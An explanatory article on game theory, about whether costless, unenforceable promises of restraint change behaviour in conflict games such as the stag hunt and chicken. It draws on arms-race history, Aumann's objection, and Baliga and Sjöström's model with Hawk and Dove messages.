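# Costless talk and unverifiable pledges in conflict games: do they produce restraint?

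## What a conflict game is and what counts as costless talk

A conflict game is a game theory model in which two rivals each choose between holding back and pressing on. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own, and each prefers a rival who holds back, whatever it chooses itself. The players may be states deciding whether to build new weapons, or companies deciding whether to release an AI system before they have finished testing it. If both press on, both suffer from the race and neither gets ahead, so both would do better if both held back. Suppose that before choosing, they exchange promises of restraint that cost nothing to make and that nobody can enforce, and neither side can check whether the other is sincere. The question is whether these promises change what either side does.

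The history of arms negotiations does not settle whether talk produces restraint. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), the first of several papers on conflict games by these two economists, describes some very different cases. In 1912 Britain tried to talk Germany out of a race in Dreadnought battleships, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. The Germans took a hard line and the race followed. In 1935 Germany signed an accord that limited its fleet to 35% of Britain's, which Hitler had no intention of respecting. The test ban treaty of 1963 may well have been sincere on both the American and the Soviet side. All of these count as costless talk, because a treaty that no authority can enforce binds nobody. Even the success of 1963 does not show that talk caused the restraint, since two governments that both want to stop may do so without a treaty.

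### One payoff table, four games

Three numbers describe the rivalry. The first, c, is a player's own cost of pressing on, which may be money or may be reluctance of some other kind. The second, μ, is the gain from pressing on alone, and the third, d, is the loss from holding back alone. If both hold back, each scores zero. One player's payoffs then look like this, with its own choice in the rows:

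| | Rival presses on | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Press on** | −c | μ − c |
| **Hold back** | −d | 0 |

The papers call the two actions hawk and dove, or "build" and "no new weapons". Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, interpret d as fear and μ as greed. If c, d and μ are all positive, a player gains whenever the rival switches from hawk to dove. The gain is μ if the player is playing hawk and d if it is playing dove. Each player is also better off by c when both play dove than when both play hawk.

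A player finds the best reply by comparing the two rows. Pressing on yields a payoff μ − c higher than holding back if the rival holds back, and d − c higher if the rival presses on. The best reply therefore depends on how c compares with μ and d.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. With the same numbers for both players, the one table gives four different games:

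| Game | d | μ | c | Advantage of pressing on if rival holds back | Advantage of pressing on if rival presses on | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +2 | Both hold back, or both press on |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 | Both press on |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2 | +2 | −1 | One presses on and the other holds back |
| Restraint always best | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | Both hold back |

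The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In the conflict version, if both players hold back, each gets 0, and a player who alone switched to pressing on would get −1. If both press on, each gets −2, and a player who alone switched to holding back would get −4. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both players prefer the one in which they hold back.

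In the prisoner's dilemma, the bad outcome is the only stable one. Each player gets −0.5, though both could have had 0, because pressing on gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who presses on while the other gives way gains 2, a driver who gives way loses 1, and each driver loses 2 in a collision. The game has two equilibria. In each, one driver gives way and the other presses on, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way.

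In the last game, the temptation and the danger are both smaller than the cost of racing, so both players hold back without any help.

Players need not be alike, and comparing c with μ and d also sorts them into three types. A *player who prefers compromise* has c above μ, so its favourite outcome is for both to hold back. A *committed aggressor* has c below both μ and d, so it presses on whatever the rival does. An *opportunist* has c above d but below μ, so it presses on if the rival holds back and holds back if the rival presses on.

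A player that prefers compromise does not always choose restraint. Both players in the stag hunt prefer compromise, but each will still press on if it expects the other to, because holding back alone (−4) is worse than racing (−2). For such a player to hold back whatever the rival does, c must also exceed d. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) call a player that meets this extra condition a "dominant strategy dove" and one that doesn't a "coordination type". In most of their work, each player knows its own c but has to guess the rival's, and that uncertainty can do a lot of damage by itself.

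### When fear restrains and when it provokes

Players rarely know for certain what a rival will do. Say a player thinks the rival will press on with probability p. Pressing on then yields −c + μ(1 − p) on average and holding back yields −dp, so the net gain from pressing on is

μ − c + (d − μ)p.

In the stag hunt this is −1 + 3p, so the player presses on if p is above one third. In chicken it is 2 − 3p, so the player presses on if p is below two thirds. At exactly those thresholds a player is indifferent, so each of these two games has one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with those probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma the expression is 0.5 + 3p, which is positive for every p, and in the fourth game it is −1 for every p.

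When d is larger than μ, a player is more inclined to act aggressively the more it expects its rival to do so, and economists call the two sides' aggression *strategic complements*. When d is smaller than μ, expecting aggression makes a player more inclined to hold back, and the actions are *strategic substitutes*. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) illustrates substitutes with two countries that can each send soldiers into a disputed territory. A country that goes in alone gets the territory without a war. If both go in, they may have a war, and if the territory is not worth one, each will stay out once it is sure that the other is going in.

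A promise of restraint lowers the rival's p if the rival believes it. A lower p makes the rival more willing to hold back under complements and less willing under substitutes. In the chicken game above, a player who convincingly promises to hold back therefore gives the other a reason to press on, and can expect a payoff of −1.

The kind of rivalry matters, but it is not always obvious. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives it from a model of bargaining over territory. In that model, a high cost of open conflict produces substitutes, while complements require both a low cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage. The two sides of a conflict may also differ. Jaeger and Paserman, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had either no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly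 a deterrent one.

### What makes talk cheap

The standard definition comes from Farrell (1987), *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, which described cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". In a conflict game, costless means that sending a message does not change the payoff table. Nonbinding means that the speaker can still choose either action afterwards. Nonverifiable means that no third party, such as a court, can establish whether the message was true.

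*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can matter even though they don't affect payoffs directly, because people respond to them and those responses affect payoffs. In the conflict game, a message can change the listener's response only by changing p, the listener's estimate of what the speaker will do, because everything else in the expression above is fixed. A promise therefore cannot change the listener's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma or in the fourth game, where restraint is always best, because in each game the best choice is the same at every p. Promises in the fourth game will still appear to work, since every player who makes one will keep it.

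Several other ways of influencing a rival resemble cheap talk and work differently:

- **A costly signal** is an act that would be too expensive for a player who did not mean what it conveys. The textbook case is education. An able worker can afford to study for longer than a less able one would be willing to, so the extra years tell an employer something that a bare claim of ability would not.
- **A binding commitment** removes an option or makes it ruinous. Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, defined a strategic move as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". American soldiers stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War are an example that Baliga and Sjöström take from him: with its honour and reputation standing there in uniform, the United States could hardly have declined to resist an attack, and the Soviet Union knew it.
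- **Verifiable disclosure** conveys something that the speaker cannot fake. In a model of arms inspections in *The Hobbesian Trap*, an unarmed country can let inspectors confirm that it has no weapons, while an armed one can never obtain that certificate. If the country's rival would attack only out of fear, refusing the inspectors is as good as a confession.

Inspectors can count weapons but cannot verify intentions. A statement such as "we would rather not race" describes preferences, and a committed aggressor can make it as easily as anyone else. The line between costless talk and other commitments is less clear in practice than in theory, because a promise is no longer strictly costless if breaking it would harm whoever made it.

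### Where the idea comes from

Research on costless talk in conflict games combines two lines of work, one on mutual fear and one on communication. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) described how fear can escalate between people who mean each other no harm. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar might prefer to leave quietly, and the householder might prefer to let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to analyse the security dilemma, in which the arms that one state buys for its own defence make its neighbours less safe and push them to arm as well. Jervis attributed such spirals partly to irrationality, in that states fail to understand their situation. Neither argument relied on a theory of what words can convey.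 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) provided one by studying costless messages from someone who knows something to someone who has to act on it. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper combined the two lines of work in a game where both rivals hold private information, and both talk and act.

Crawford and Sobel showed that a speaker with a limited motive to exaggerate can still convey something true if the message is vague. Farrell and Rabin explain this with a worker, Sally, who would like her employer to think her somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she lands in a job she cannot do. Exact claims are useless because Sally would inflate any figure she gave, and inflate it further if the employer discounted it, but broad categories can be credible. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and Sally wants to be treated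 as 0.05 better than she is. In the standard version of the model, three categories are then possible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If Sally's true ability is 0.10, she would like the employer to take her for 0.15. Saying "low" gets her treated as about 0.07, and saying "middling" as 0.30, which is much higher than she wants. So she says "low", which is true. As the wish to exaggerate grows, fewer categories are possible, and once she wants to pass for at least 0.25 better than she is, her words convey no information.

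Every player in a conflict game wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. At first sight, this makes promises of restraint uninformative, because aggressors and peacemakers have the same reason to send the same reassuring message. Sally is in the same position if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability. The employer then learns nothing from what she says.

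### Why talk can always fail

A listener may ignore a speaker even when the speaker has no reason to lie. If one side ignores whatever the other says, the speaker gains nothing by making its messages depend on the truth, and may as well choose them at random. If the messages are random, the listener gains nothing by paying attention to them. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium or an *uninformative equilibrium*. Every game with costless talk has one, however closely the players' interests agree, because the argument doesn't depend on the particular payoffs.

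Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a description of people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They point out that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right, and it gives a reason to expect the informative equilibrium in easy cases. But it is a judgement about how people use language, not a theorem about rational players, and Farrell and Rabin concede that nobody has settled exactly how to build it into the theory. A theorist can prove that an equilibrium exists in which messages change behaviour, but that proof doesn't show that actual rivals will play it.

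In the stag hunt, the same difficulty complicates the study of real promises, because the game has an equilibrium in which both sides hold back without communicating. If they exchange promises and both ignore them, they can still both hold back. An observer would see two pledges followed by two acts of restraint, just as if the pledges had worked. To tell the cases apart, the observer would have to know what the rivals would have done without communicating.

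## When both sides know each other's aims: which promises of restraint can be believed

When two rivals know each other's payoffs, it is easiest to work out what they would have done without talking. Neither has any preferences to reveal, so a message can only be about what the speaker is going to do. If the talk is also public, so that both sides know every message exchanged, game theory implies a strict limit on what talk can achieve.

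### Talk can choose among equilibria but cannot add one

Talk does not change the payoffs or the available actions. Both sides have seen the same messages, so each knows what information the other has. Each side then chooses a best reply to what it expects its rival to do. Whatever they said, their play after talking must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Different conversations can lead to different equilibria, and players who pick their words at random can produce a mixture, such as one equilibrium half of the time and another the other half. Talk cannot produce anything else if players have no trouble sending and understanding messages. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) describes this as a well-known result.

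The stag hunt (d = 4, μ = 1, c = 2) has three equilibria. Each side gets 0 if both hold back, −2 if both press on, and −4/3 on average if both choose at random. Talk could therefore raise each rival's payoff from −2 to 0, but the result does not rule out talk that lowers it from 0 to −2.

The prisoner's dilemma (d = 4, μ = 1, c = 0.5) has only one equilibrium, in which both sides press on, whatever they have said to each other. Farrell and Rabin explain why talk fails here with two tests of a statement of intent. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to hold back fails both tests. If the rival believes the promise, the speaker gains 0.5 by breaking it, and a speaker who never meant to keep it wants the rival to believe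 it just as much. Even a rival who believes the promise does better by pressing on.

Farrell and Rabin add that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a different game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other does. With the payoffs used here, a player who got more than 0.5 of extra satisfaction from mutual restraint would no longer gain by exploiting a rival who held back, and the game would become a stag hunt. If promises seem to work in a prisoner's dilemma, the players may have payoffs that the table leaves out.

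### An evolutionary reply

The result assumes that each player chooses the best reply to what it expects the other to do. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) drops that assumption and simulates populations whose members tend to copy those who score well. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + r, and the cooperator gets −r. Before playing, each player can signal an intention to cooperate.

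The model has four strategies. Unconditional cooperators always signal and always cooperate. Conditional cooperators also signal, but cooperate only with players who have signalled. Open defectors stay silent and defect, while false promisers signal and then defect. Conditional cooperators and false promisers also incur a "reasoning cost" for the thinking their behaviour requires.

In a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, cooperation survives only if selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have little influence on whom players copy. When selection is weakest and reasoning carries no payoff penalty, each strategy has about a quarter of the population, as random copying would produce. With stronger selection, false promisers take over if reasoning carries no penalty. If it carries a small one, open defectors eventually replace them, because trying to deceive defectors gains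 nothing and still incurs the penalty.

The outcome changes when the players sit on a square grid of 40,000 positions and interact only with their four neighbours. With r = 0.2 and a reasoning cost between about 0.16 and 0.26, the false promisers die out and the other three strategies survive in a cycle. Open defectors displace unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators displace open defectors, and unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones because they get the same cooperation without the reasoning cost. Above a cost of about 0.27, open defectors dominate. Talk matters here because the conditional cooperators, who act on the signals, sustain cooperation. In a much milder dilemma (r = 0.02), unconditional cooperators can survive in clusters even after the conditional cooperators have died out, so cooperation depends less on talk.

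This model is an exception to the claim that costless talk never helps in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help two calculating rivals who meet only once. Signaling is free in the model, but a false promiser incurs a reasoning cost that an open defector avoids. Once that cost has eliminated the false promisers, every player who signals cooperates with others who signal, so the signal is credible. The simulations cover only four of the eight possible strategies, on one kind of grid, and they model a population of thousands rather than two governments or two companies.

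### Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, a promise to hold back is self-committing. If the rival believes it and holds back, the speaker gets 0 by keeping the promise and −1 by breaking it. Both sides also prefer the outcome in which both hold back, so a short conversation seems enough to get them there.

Robert Aumann, the game theorist, argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that it isn't. In Farrell and Rabin's telling, two hunters called Artemis and Calliope face these payoffs, with Artemis's first in each cell:

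| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Subtracting 9 from every payoff turns this into a conflict game with c = 2, μ = 1 and d = 9, where hunting stag means holding back. The stag hunt used so far has the same c and μ, but its d is 4. The larger d makes trust harder, because Artemis should hunt stag only if she is at least seven eighths sure that Calliope will, rather than two thirds sure as when d = 4.

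The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever Artemis hunts, she does better if Calliope hunts stag. She gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag herself, and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts rabbits.
2. Calliope will hunt stag if she is convinced that Artemis will. Artemis therefore wants to convince her, whatever she actually plans to do.
3. Talk is free, so Artemis will say "I will hunt stag" whatever she plans to do.
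4. A statement that Artemis would make under any plan tells Calliope nothing about which plan she has.
5. Calliope should therefore expect exactly what she expected before Artemis spoke, and should act accordingly.

The same reasoning applies to an agreement between the two sides. Aumann, quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), concludes that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

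This is a serious problem for pledges of restraint in general, because the first premise is true of every conflict game by definition. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, show the source of the problem using two firms that can each invest 90 and get back 100 if both invest. Each firm also receives an amount x whenever the other invests, whatever it does itself. If x is small, a promise to invest is self-committing whether x is positive or negative. It is self-signalling only if x is zero or less, because with a positive x a firm that does not intend to invest still wants the other to do so. In a conflict game, μ corresponds to x for a player that presses on, and μ is positive.

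### Which premise the critics reject

Under the third premise, Artemis already has a plan when she speaks. In a 1988 article that Charness quotes, Farrell accepts that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses her action before her message, but he finds matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first. If Artemis has not yet decided, she has no plan to hide. If she then says she will hunt stag and expects Calliope to believe her, her best choice is to hunt stag, which gives her 9 instead of 8.

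Aumann's defenders can answer that the dispute is over whether Artemis would expect to be believed. Baliga and Morris describe a speaker who thinks the listener will probably ignore her but might not. Suppose Calliope will hunt rabbits unless she believes Artemis's promise to hunt stag, and Artemis thinks Calliope is as likely to believe it as not. After making the promise, Artemis would get 4.5 on average from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits. If she stays silent and hunts rabbits, she gets 7. So she makes the promise and breaks it. She would keep it only if she thought the chance of being believed was above seven eighths.

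Charness notes that each position is therefore self-consistent. If Artemis is confident that Calliope will believe her, she keeps her word, and Calliope is right to believe it. If she doubts it, she lies, and Calliope is right to ignore her. Payoffs alone do not determine which of these happens.

Farrell and Rabin grant that the promise is not self-signalling, but they reject the conclusion that it will therefore have no effect. They "suspect", without proving it, that talk will do a good deal to bring people to hunt the stag. They support this with the case of two competing firms, one of which says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm wants the other to cut output even if it means to cheat, so Aumann's objection applies in full. Yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, which would make little sense if they had no effect. Farrell and Rabin also point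 out that the invitation becomes self-signalling if a firm that cheats ends up much worse off than if the two had never tried to cooperate, because the firm then loses more in later rounds than it gains by lying in the first.

Aumann did persuade John Harsanyi, who had developed a theory with Reinhard Selten of how players choose among equilibria. The theory gave weight to *payoff dominance*, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, and to *risk dominance*, which in these symmetric games favours the action that does better when the rival is equally likely to take either action. In both stag hunts here, risk dominance favours pressing on. Charness quotes Harsanyi as writing in 1995 that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

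Laboratory results are mixed. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, report results that support Aumann, while Charness found that promises worked well if players made them before choosing an action. Aumann's argument that a promise is no evidence of a decision already made seems right, but a promise could still affect a decision that is open. A government can make the same promise whether it has secretly ordered new missiles or is still deciding, but Farrell's reply applies only in the second case.

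### Why announcements fail in chicken

In chicken (d = 1, μ = 4, c = 2), a rival who believes a promise of restraint will press on. The promise is self-committing, because holding back is the speaker's best reply to a rival who presses on, but no speaker, honest or not, wants the rival to believe it. The useful statement is the threat "I will press on", because a rival who believes it holds back. Aumann's objection to the promise in the stag hunt also applies to this threat, since even a player who secretly means to give way would like the rival to believe it.

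If the two sides don't talk and neither has a reason to expect the other to yield, the natural equilibrium is for each to choose at random, pressing on with probability two thirds. Pressing on then earns an average of −2 + 4 × 1/3 = −2/3, the same as holding back, which earns −1 × 2/3. Both sides press on four times in nine, exactly one does so four times in nine, and both hold back once in nine.

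Now suppose each side announces at the same moment what it will do. If the announcements differ, both sides follow them. If they are the same, the sides go back to choosing at random. Each side's payoff then depends on the announcements as follows:

| | Rival announces "press on" | Rival announces "hold back" |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce "press on"** | −2/3 | 2 |
| **Announce "hold back"** | −1 | −2/3 |

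Announcing "press on" is better in both columns. Both sides therefore make the threat, the threats cancel out, and the players end up where they would have been without talking. Offering to yield is worse than refusing to agree in any conflict game of this kind, because a side that gives way loses d for certain, while in random play its average loss is only d multiplied by the chance that the rival presses on.

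Talk could work better when only one side can speak. If the listener believes the threat, the speaker gets 2 and the listener gets −1. Farrell and Rabin note more generally that when each side wants to lead, two announcements can block each other even though either would have worked alone, unless both sides already know who is in charge.

### Farrell's entry game

Farrell reached a more favourable result in 1987 for two firms considering entering a market with room for only one. In his model, talk partly coordinates their choices. The game resembles chicken, since each firm wants to be the one that enters and both suffer if both enter, but the result does not carry over to chicken because the payoffs differ in one respect.

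In *Notes on Item 30*, Rasmusen (2001) describes a game in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. If only one enters, it gets M and the other gets B, which is positive but smaller than M. If both enter, each loses L, and if both stay out, each gets 0. Rasmusen calls the assumption that B is positive crucial and unusual. Normally a firm that stays out of a market would get nothing whatever the other firm did. He suggests that the assumption would be justified if the firms also competed in a second market and entering the first raised the entrant's costs in the second.

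Because B is positive, a firm that stays out wants the other to enter. In a conflict game, a player that holds back always wants its rival to hold back too. Farrell's game is therefore not a conflict game, and Aumann's objection does not apply to it. A firm that says "I am going in" wants to be believed only if it does intend to enter. If it intended to stay out, it would be discouraging its rival from an entry that would benefit the firm itself.

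For example, if M = 2, B = 1 and L = 1, each firm enters with probability M/(B + L + M) = 1/2 without talk and earns 0.5 on average. With talk, the firms first announce "in" or "out" under the same rule as before. They follow announcements that differ, and otherwise choose at random. If the other firm says "in", saying "out" earns 1 and saying "in" earns 0.5, so this time giving way is better. If the other firm says "out", saying "in" earns 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm says "in" three quarters of the time. The announcements differ in three cases out of eight, and each firm's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The chance that exactly one firm enters rises from 50% to about 69%.

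More rounds of talk can help in the entry game, but they offer less in chicken. Farrell and Rabin report a 1994 result of Rabin's: with enough rounds of talk, each player gets, in every plausible equilibrium, at least what it would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium. In the entry game this guarantees each firm 1, which is more than one round achieves. In the chicken example it guarantees each side only −1, which is less than the −2/3 each already gets without talking.

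*Let's talk it over* reworks Farrell's analysis for players who reason only a limited number of steps ahead instead of playing an equilibrium. It partly supports Farrell and Rabin's assumptions about how players use language.

### Tossing a coin with words

Rivals in chicken can still use talk if they stop announcing intentions. They can agree that each will say "odd" or "even" at the same moment, picking the word at random with equal chances. If the words match, side A presses on and side B holds back. If they differ, the roles reverse. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*.

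Neither side can rig the result, because as long as B chooses evenly between the two words, A has a one-half chance of a match whichever word A says, and vice versa. Neither side gains by disobeying the result either. The loser expects the winner to press on, so it gets −1 by holding back and would get −2 by fighting. The winner expects the loser to hold back, so it gets 2 by pressing on and would get 0 by showing restraint. Each side's average payoff is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, compared with −2/3 without talk.

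With the lottery, exactly one side holds back every time, so the chance that both press on falls from four ninths to zero. The average number of sides that hold back rises from two thirds to one, but the chance that both hold back falls from one ninth to zero. The talk produces some restraint even though neither side promises any, and a coin toss that both sides could see would have the same effect.

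Rivals may not reach this arrangement. Farrell and Rabin doubt that fair lotteries emerge from ordinary conversation, even in a game where the loser still gains something. They think it more plausible that each player will argue for the outcome it likes best. Chicken adds another difficulty, because the loser of the toss gets −1 and would rather reopen the matter and return to random play, which yields −2/3 on average. The lottery works only if the loser is sure that the winner will go ahead regardless.

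Blume found that players can get past the limit on what public talk achieves if they may fail to understand each other. In his version of chicken, both sides get 4 if both hold back and 0 if both press on. If only one presses on, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. When the players use a coin toss to decide who presses on, and both understand the result, each gets 3.5 on average. Blume then supposes that each player has a one-third chance of not understanding the other's words, and that both know this. A player who cannot tell who won the toss holds back, so both sides hold back whenever the winner misses the message. The three outcomes other than a collision then each occur one third of the time, which raises the average to about 3.67. No mixture of the game's three equilibria could produce mutual restraint without some risk of a collision. Both sides hold back only in the equilibrium where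 they choose at random, and in that equilibrium they sometimes both press on.

Whether the trick helps depends on the payoffs. In the chicken example used here, each side gets 0 when both hold back, which is less than the 0.5 each gets from the lottery, so the same pattern of confusion would lower the average payoff to one third. Larger groups have another way to get past the limit. Blume notes that with at least four players, private conversations among some of them can lead to outcomes that public talk cannot. Two players can't do this because each sees every message.

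For players who know each other's payoffs, meet once and understand each other perfectly, the possibilities are these:

| Game | Can talk change what they do? | Through what |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Pressing on is best whatever the listener believes |
| Stag hunt | Yes, but Aumann disputes that promises will | A promise that the speaker wants to keep if the listener believes it |
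| Chicken | Yes, but competing threats cancel out | A shared coin toss that decides which side holds back |
| Farrell's entry game (not a conflict game) | Yes, in part | Announcements that differ, because giving way pays |
| Restraint always best | No | Both sides hold back anyway |

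## When each side fears the other may be an aggressor: how messages can prevent a race

Two rivals who both prefer compromise, and know this about each other, are in a stag hunt and can hold back without talking. If each has a small doubt about the other, the equilibrium in which both hold back can disappear. Talk can then do more than select among equilibria, because a message can change what the listener believes about the speaker's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes rivalries in which nobody holds back in the only equilibrium without talk, but talk adds an equilibrium in which almost everyone does.

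### How a few aggressors can start a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player knows its own cost of pressing on (c) but not its rival's. The two costs are independent, so a player cannot infer its rival's cost from its own. The gain from pressing on alone (μ) and the loss from holding back alone (d) are public and the same for both players. They also assume that every possible cost is below d, so no player would hold back against a rival certain to press on.

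Suppose that c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, d is 1.2, and μ is 3/320, or about 0.0094. (This value of μ makes some later numbers round.) Committed aggressors have c below μ, so they make up less than 1% of players. Everyone else prefers compromise, and in 98% of pairs both players prefer it.

A player presses on if its cost is below μ + (d − μ)p, where p is the chance that the rival presses on. With these numbers, that is 0.0094 + 1.1906p. The players can then reason as follows:

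1. Committed aggressors press on whatever they expect, so p is at least 0.009.
2. A player with a cost just above 0.009 would hold back if it were sure of its rival, but it can't be. With p at 0.009 or more, anyone with a cost below 0.021 does better by pressing on.
3. The rival can work this out too, so p is at least 0.021, and now anyone with a cost below 0.034 presses on.
4. The next cut-off is 0.050. The cut-offs keep climbing, and the eighteenth is above 1, which is the highest cost anyone can have.

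So everyone presses on, including a player with a cost of 1, who gets −1 from the race and would have got 0 if both had held back. The steps all take place in the players' reasoning, before anyone acts. If aggressors are rarer, the chain of reasoning is longer, but it doesn't stop. If μ were 0.00001, so that one player in 100,000 was a committed aggressor, the cut-off would pass 1 at the 55th step.

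The chain can stop only at a player who would hold back even though everyone with a lower cost presses on. Write F(c) for the share of players whose cost is at most c. A player with cost c then expects its rival to press on with probability F(c), and its net gain from pressing on is

F(c)d − c + [1 − F(c)]μ.

If F(c)d is at least c, this gain is positive for every positive μ. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* requires that F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c. The example meets it, because F(c) = c and 1.2c is never less than c. Their Theorem 1 shows that if the condition holds, the only equilibrium is the one in which all players press on, and that if it fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back.

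The condition fails when low costs are rare. If the share of players with a cost of at most c were c² instead of c, there would be an equilibrium in which the chain stopped at a cost of 0.0095 and only about one player in 11,000 pressed on. The condition also fails when each side has a fairly good idea of the other's cost, because then hardly anyone has a cost just above the aggressors' and the chain cannot spread. The doubt must also be mutual, because no chain can start if one side's preferences are public.

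The assumption that every cost is below d matters as much as the multiplier condition. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström work out where the chain stops without that assumption. If costs in the example ran from 0 to 1.5, a fifth of players would hold back whatever their rivals did. The chain would then stop at a cost of about 0.045, and only 3% of players would press on, leaving little for talk to prevent.

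### Why honest labels fail

Now suppose both players simultaneously say either "Dove" or "Hawk" before they choose. In the obvious scheme, peaceful players say Dove and tough players say Hawk. Two Doves would lead to restraint, and a Hawk from either side would warn the other and lead to a race.

Suppose players with a cost below 0.2 say Hawk and the rest say Dove. A committed aggressor who says Hawk always meets a rival who presses on. If it says Dove instead, 80% of rivals hold back and it gains μ against each of them, so it says Dove. A player with a cost of 0.15 has an even stronger reason to switch. It gets −0.15 by saying Hawk, but an average of −0.03 by saying Dove and then holding back against other Doves. No player wants to say Hawk, so saying Dove conveys no information.

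One possible fix is to reward players for saying Hawk by having rivals hold back against a Hawk at least as often as against a Dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this cannot work when the multiplier condition holds. Two players who have both said Hawk will race, because the same chain runs among the low-cost players as in the whole population. Any restraint would therefore have to come from Doves facing Hawks. A Dove will hold back only if it expects some Hawks to do so too, and they show that no such arrangement leaves a player on the dividing line indifferent between the two messages, as that player must be. With a single dividing line, everyone therefore races regardless of what the players say.

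### An equilibrium with three groups

Baliga and Sjöström's solution has two dividing lines, which they call cL and cH. In the example these fall at 0.15 and 0.20, and they produce three groups:

- **The very tough** have costs below 0.15 and make up 15% of players. They include all the committed aggressors. They say Dove.
- **The middle group** has costs between 0.15 and 0.20 and makes up 5% of players. They say Hawk.
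- **The peaceful** have costs above 0.20 and make up the other 80%. They say Dove.

If both players say Hawk, both hold back. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both press on. If both say Dove, the peaceful hold back and the very tough press on. Pairs of players then meet with these results:

| Who meets whom | Messages | What they do | Share of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful and peaceful | Dove, Dove | Both hold back | 64% |
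| Middle and middle | Hawk, Hawk | Both hold back | 0.25% |
| Very tough and peaceful | Dove, Dove | The very tough player exploits the peaceful one | 24% |
| Very tough and very tough | Dove, Dove | Both press on | 2.25% |
| Middle and either other group | Hawk, Dove | Both press on | 9.5% |

Both sides hold back in 64.25% of meetings, one exploits the other in 24%, and both press on in 11.75%. Without talk, both press on every time. These numbers come from solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for this example and are not in their paper.

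Two players who both say Hawk make peace because committed aggressors never say Hawk in this equilibrium, so both players know that neither is one. They are then in an ordinary stag hunt, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint. When one player says Hawk and the other says Dove, each expects the other to press on, and the best reply to that is to press on too.

### Why each group keeps to its message

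Every player wants its rival to hold back. The rival does so 80% of the time when the player says Dove, but only 5% of the time when the player says Hawk. The advantage of saying Hawk is that the player then knows exactly what the rival will do next, while a player who says Dove and hears Dove still has to guess whether the rival is peaceful or very tough.

That knowledge is of no use to a committed aggressor, who will press on anyway, and of little use to a player with a high cost, who is content to hold back unless the rival is very likely to press on. It is most useful to players who are nearly indifferent between the two actions. In the example, the player who is exactly indifferent after two Dove messages has a cost of about 0.197 and belongs to the middle group.

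Each player chooses among three plans:

| Plan | Average payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Say Hawk, and hold back only if the rival says Hawk | −[1 − F(cH) + F(cL)]c | −0.95c |
| Say Dove, and press on whatever the rival says | [1 − F(cH)]μ − c | 0.0075 − c |
| Say Dove, and hold back only if the rival says Dove | −[F(cH) − F(cL)]c − F(cL)d | −0.05c − 0.18 |

The lower dividing line is the cost at which a player is indifferent between saying Hawk and using Dove as a trick. Setting those two payoffs equal gives

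[F(cH) − F(cL)]cL = [1 − F(cH)]μ.

The left side is what the player saves by making peace with other Hawks, and the right side is what it gains by exploiting peaceful players. In the example, both sides equal 0.0075.

At the upper dividing line, a player is indifferent between saying Hawk and saying Dove sincerely:

[1 − 2(F(cH) − F(cL))]cH = F(cL)d.

The left side is the loss from the extra races that saying Hawk causes, and the right side is the expected loss from trusting a player who says Dove and then presses on. In the example, both sides equal 0.18.

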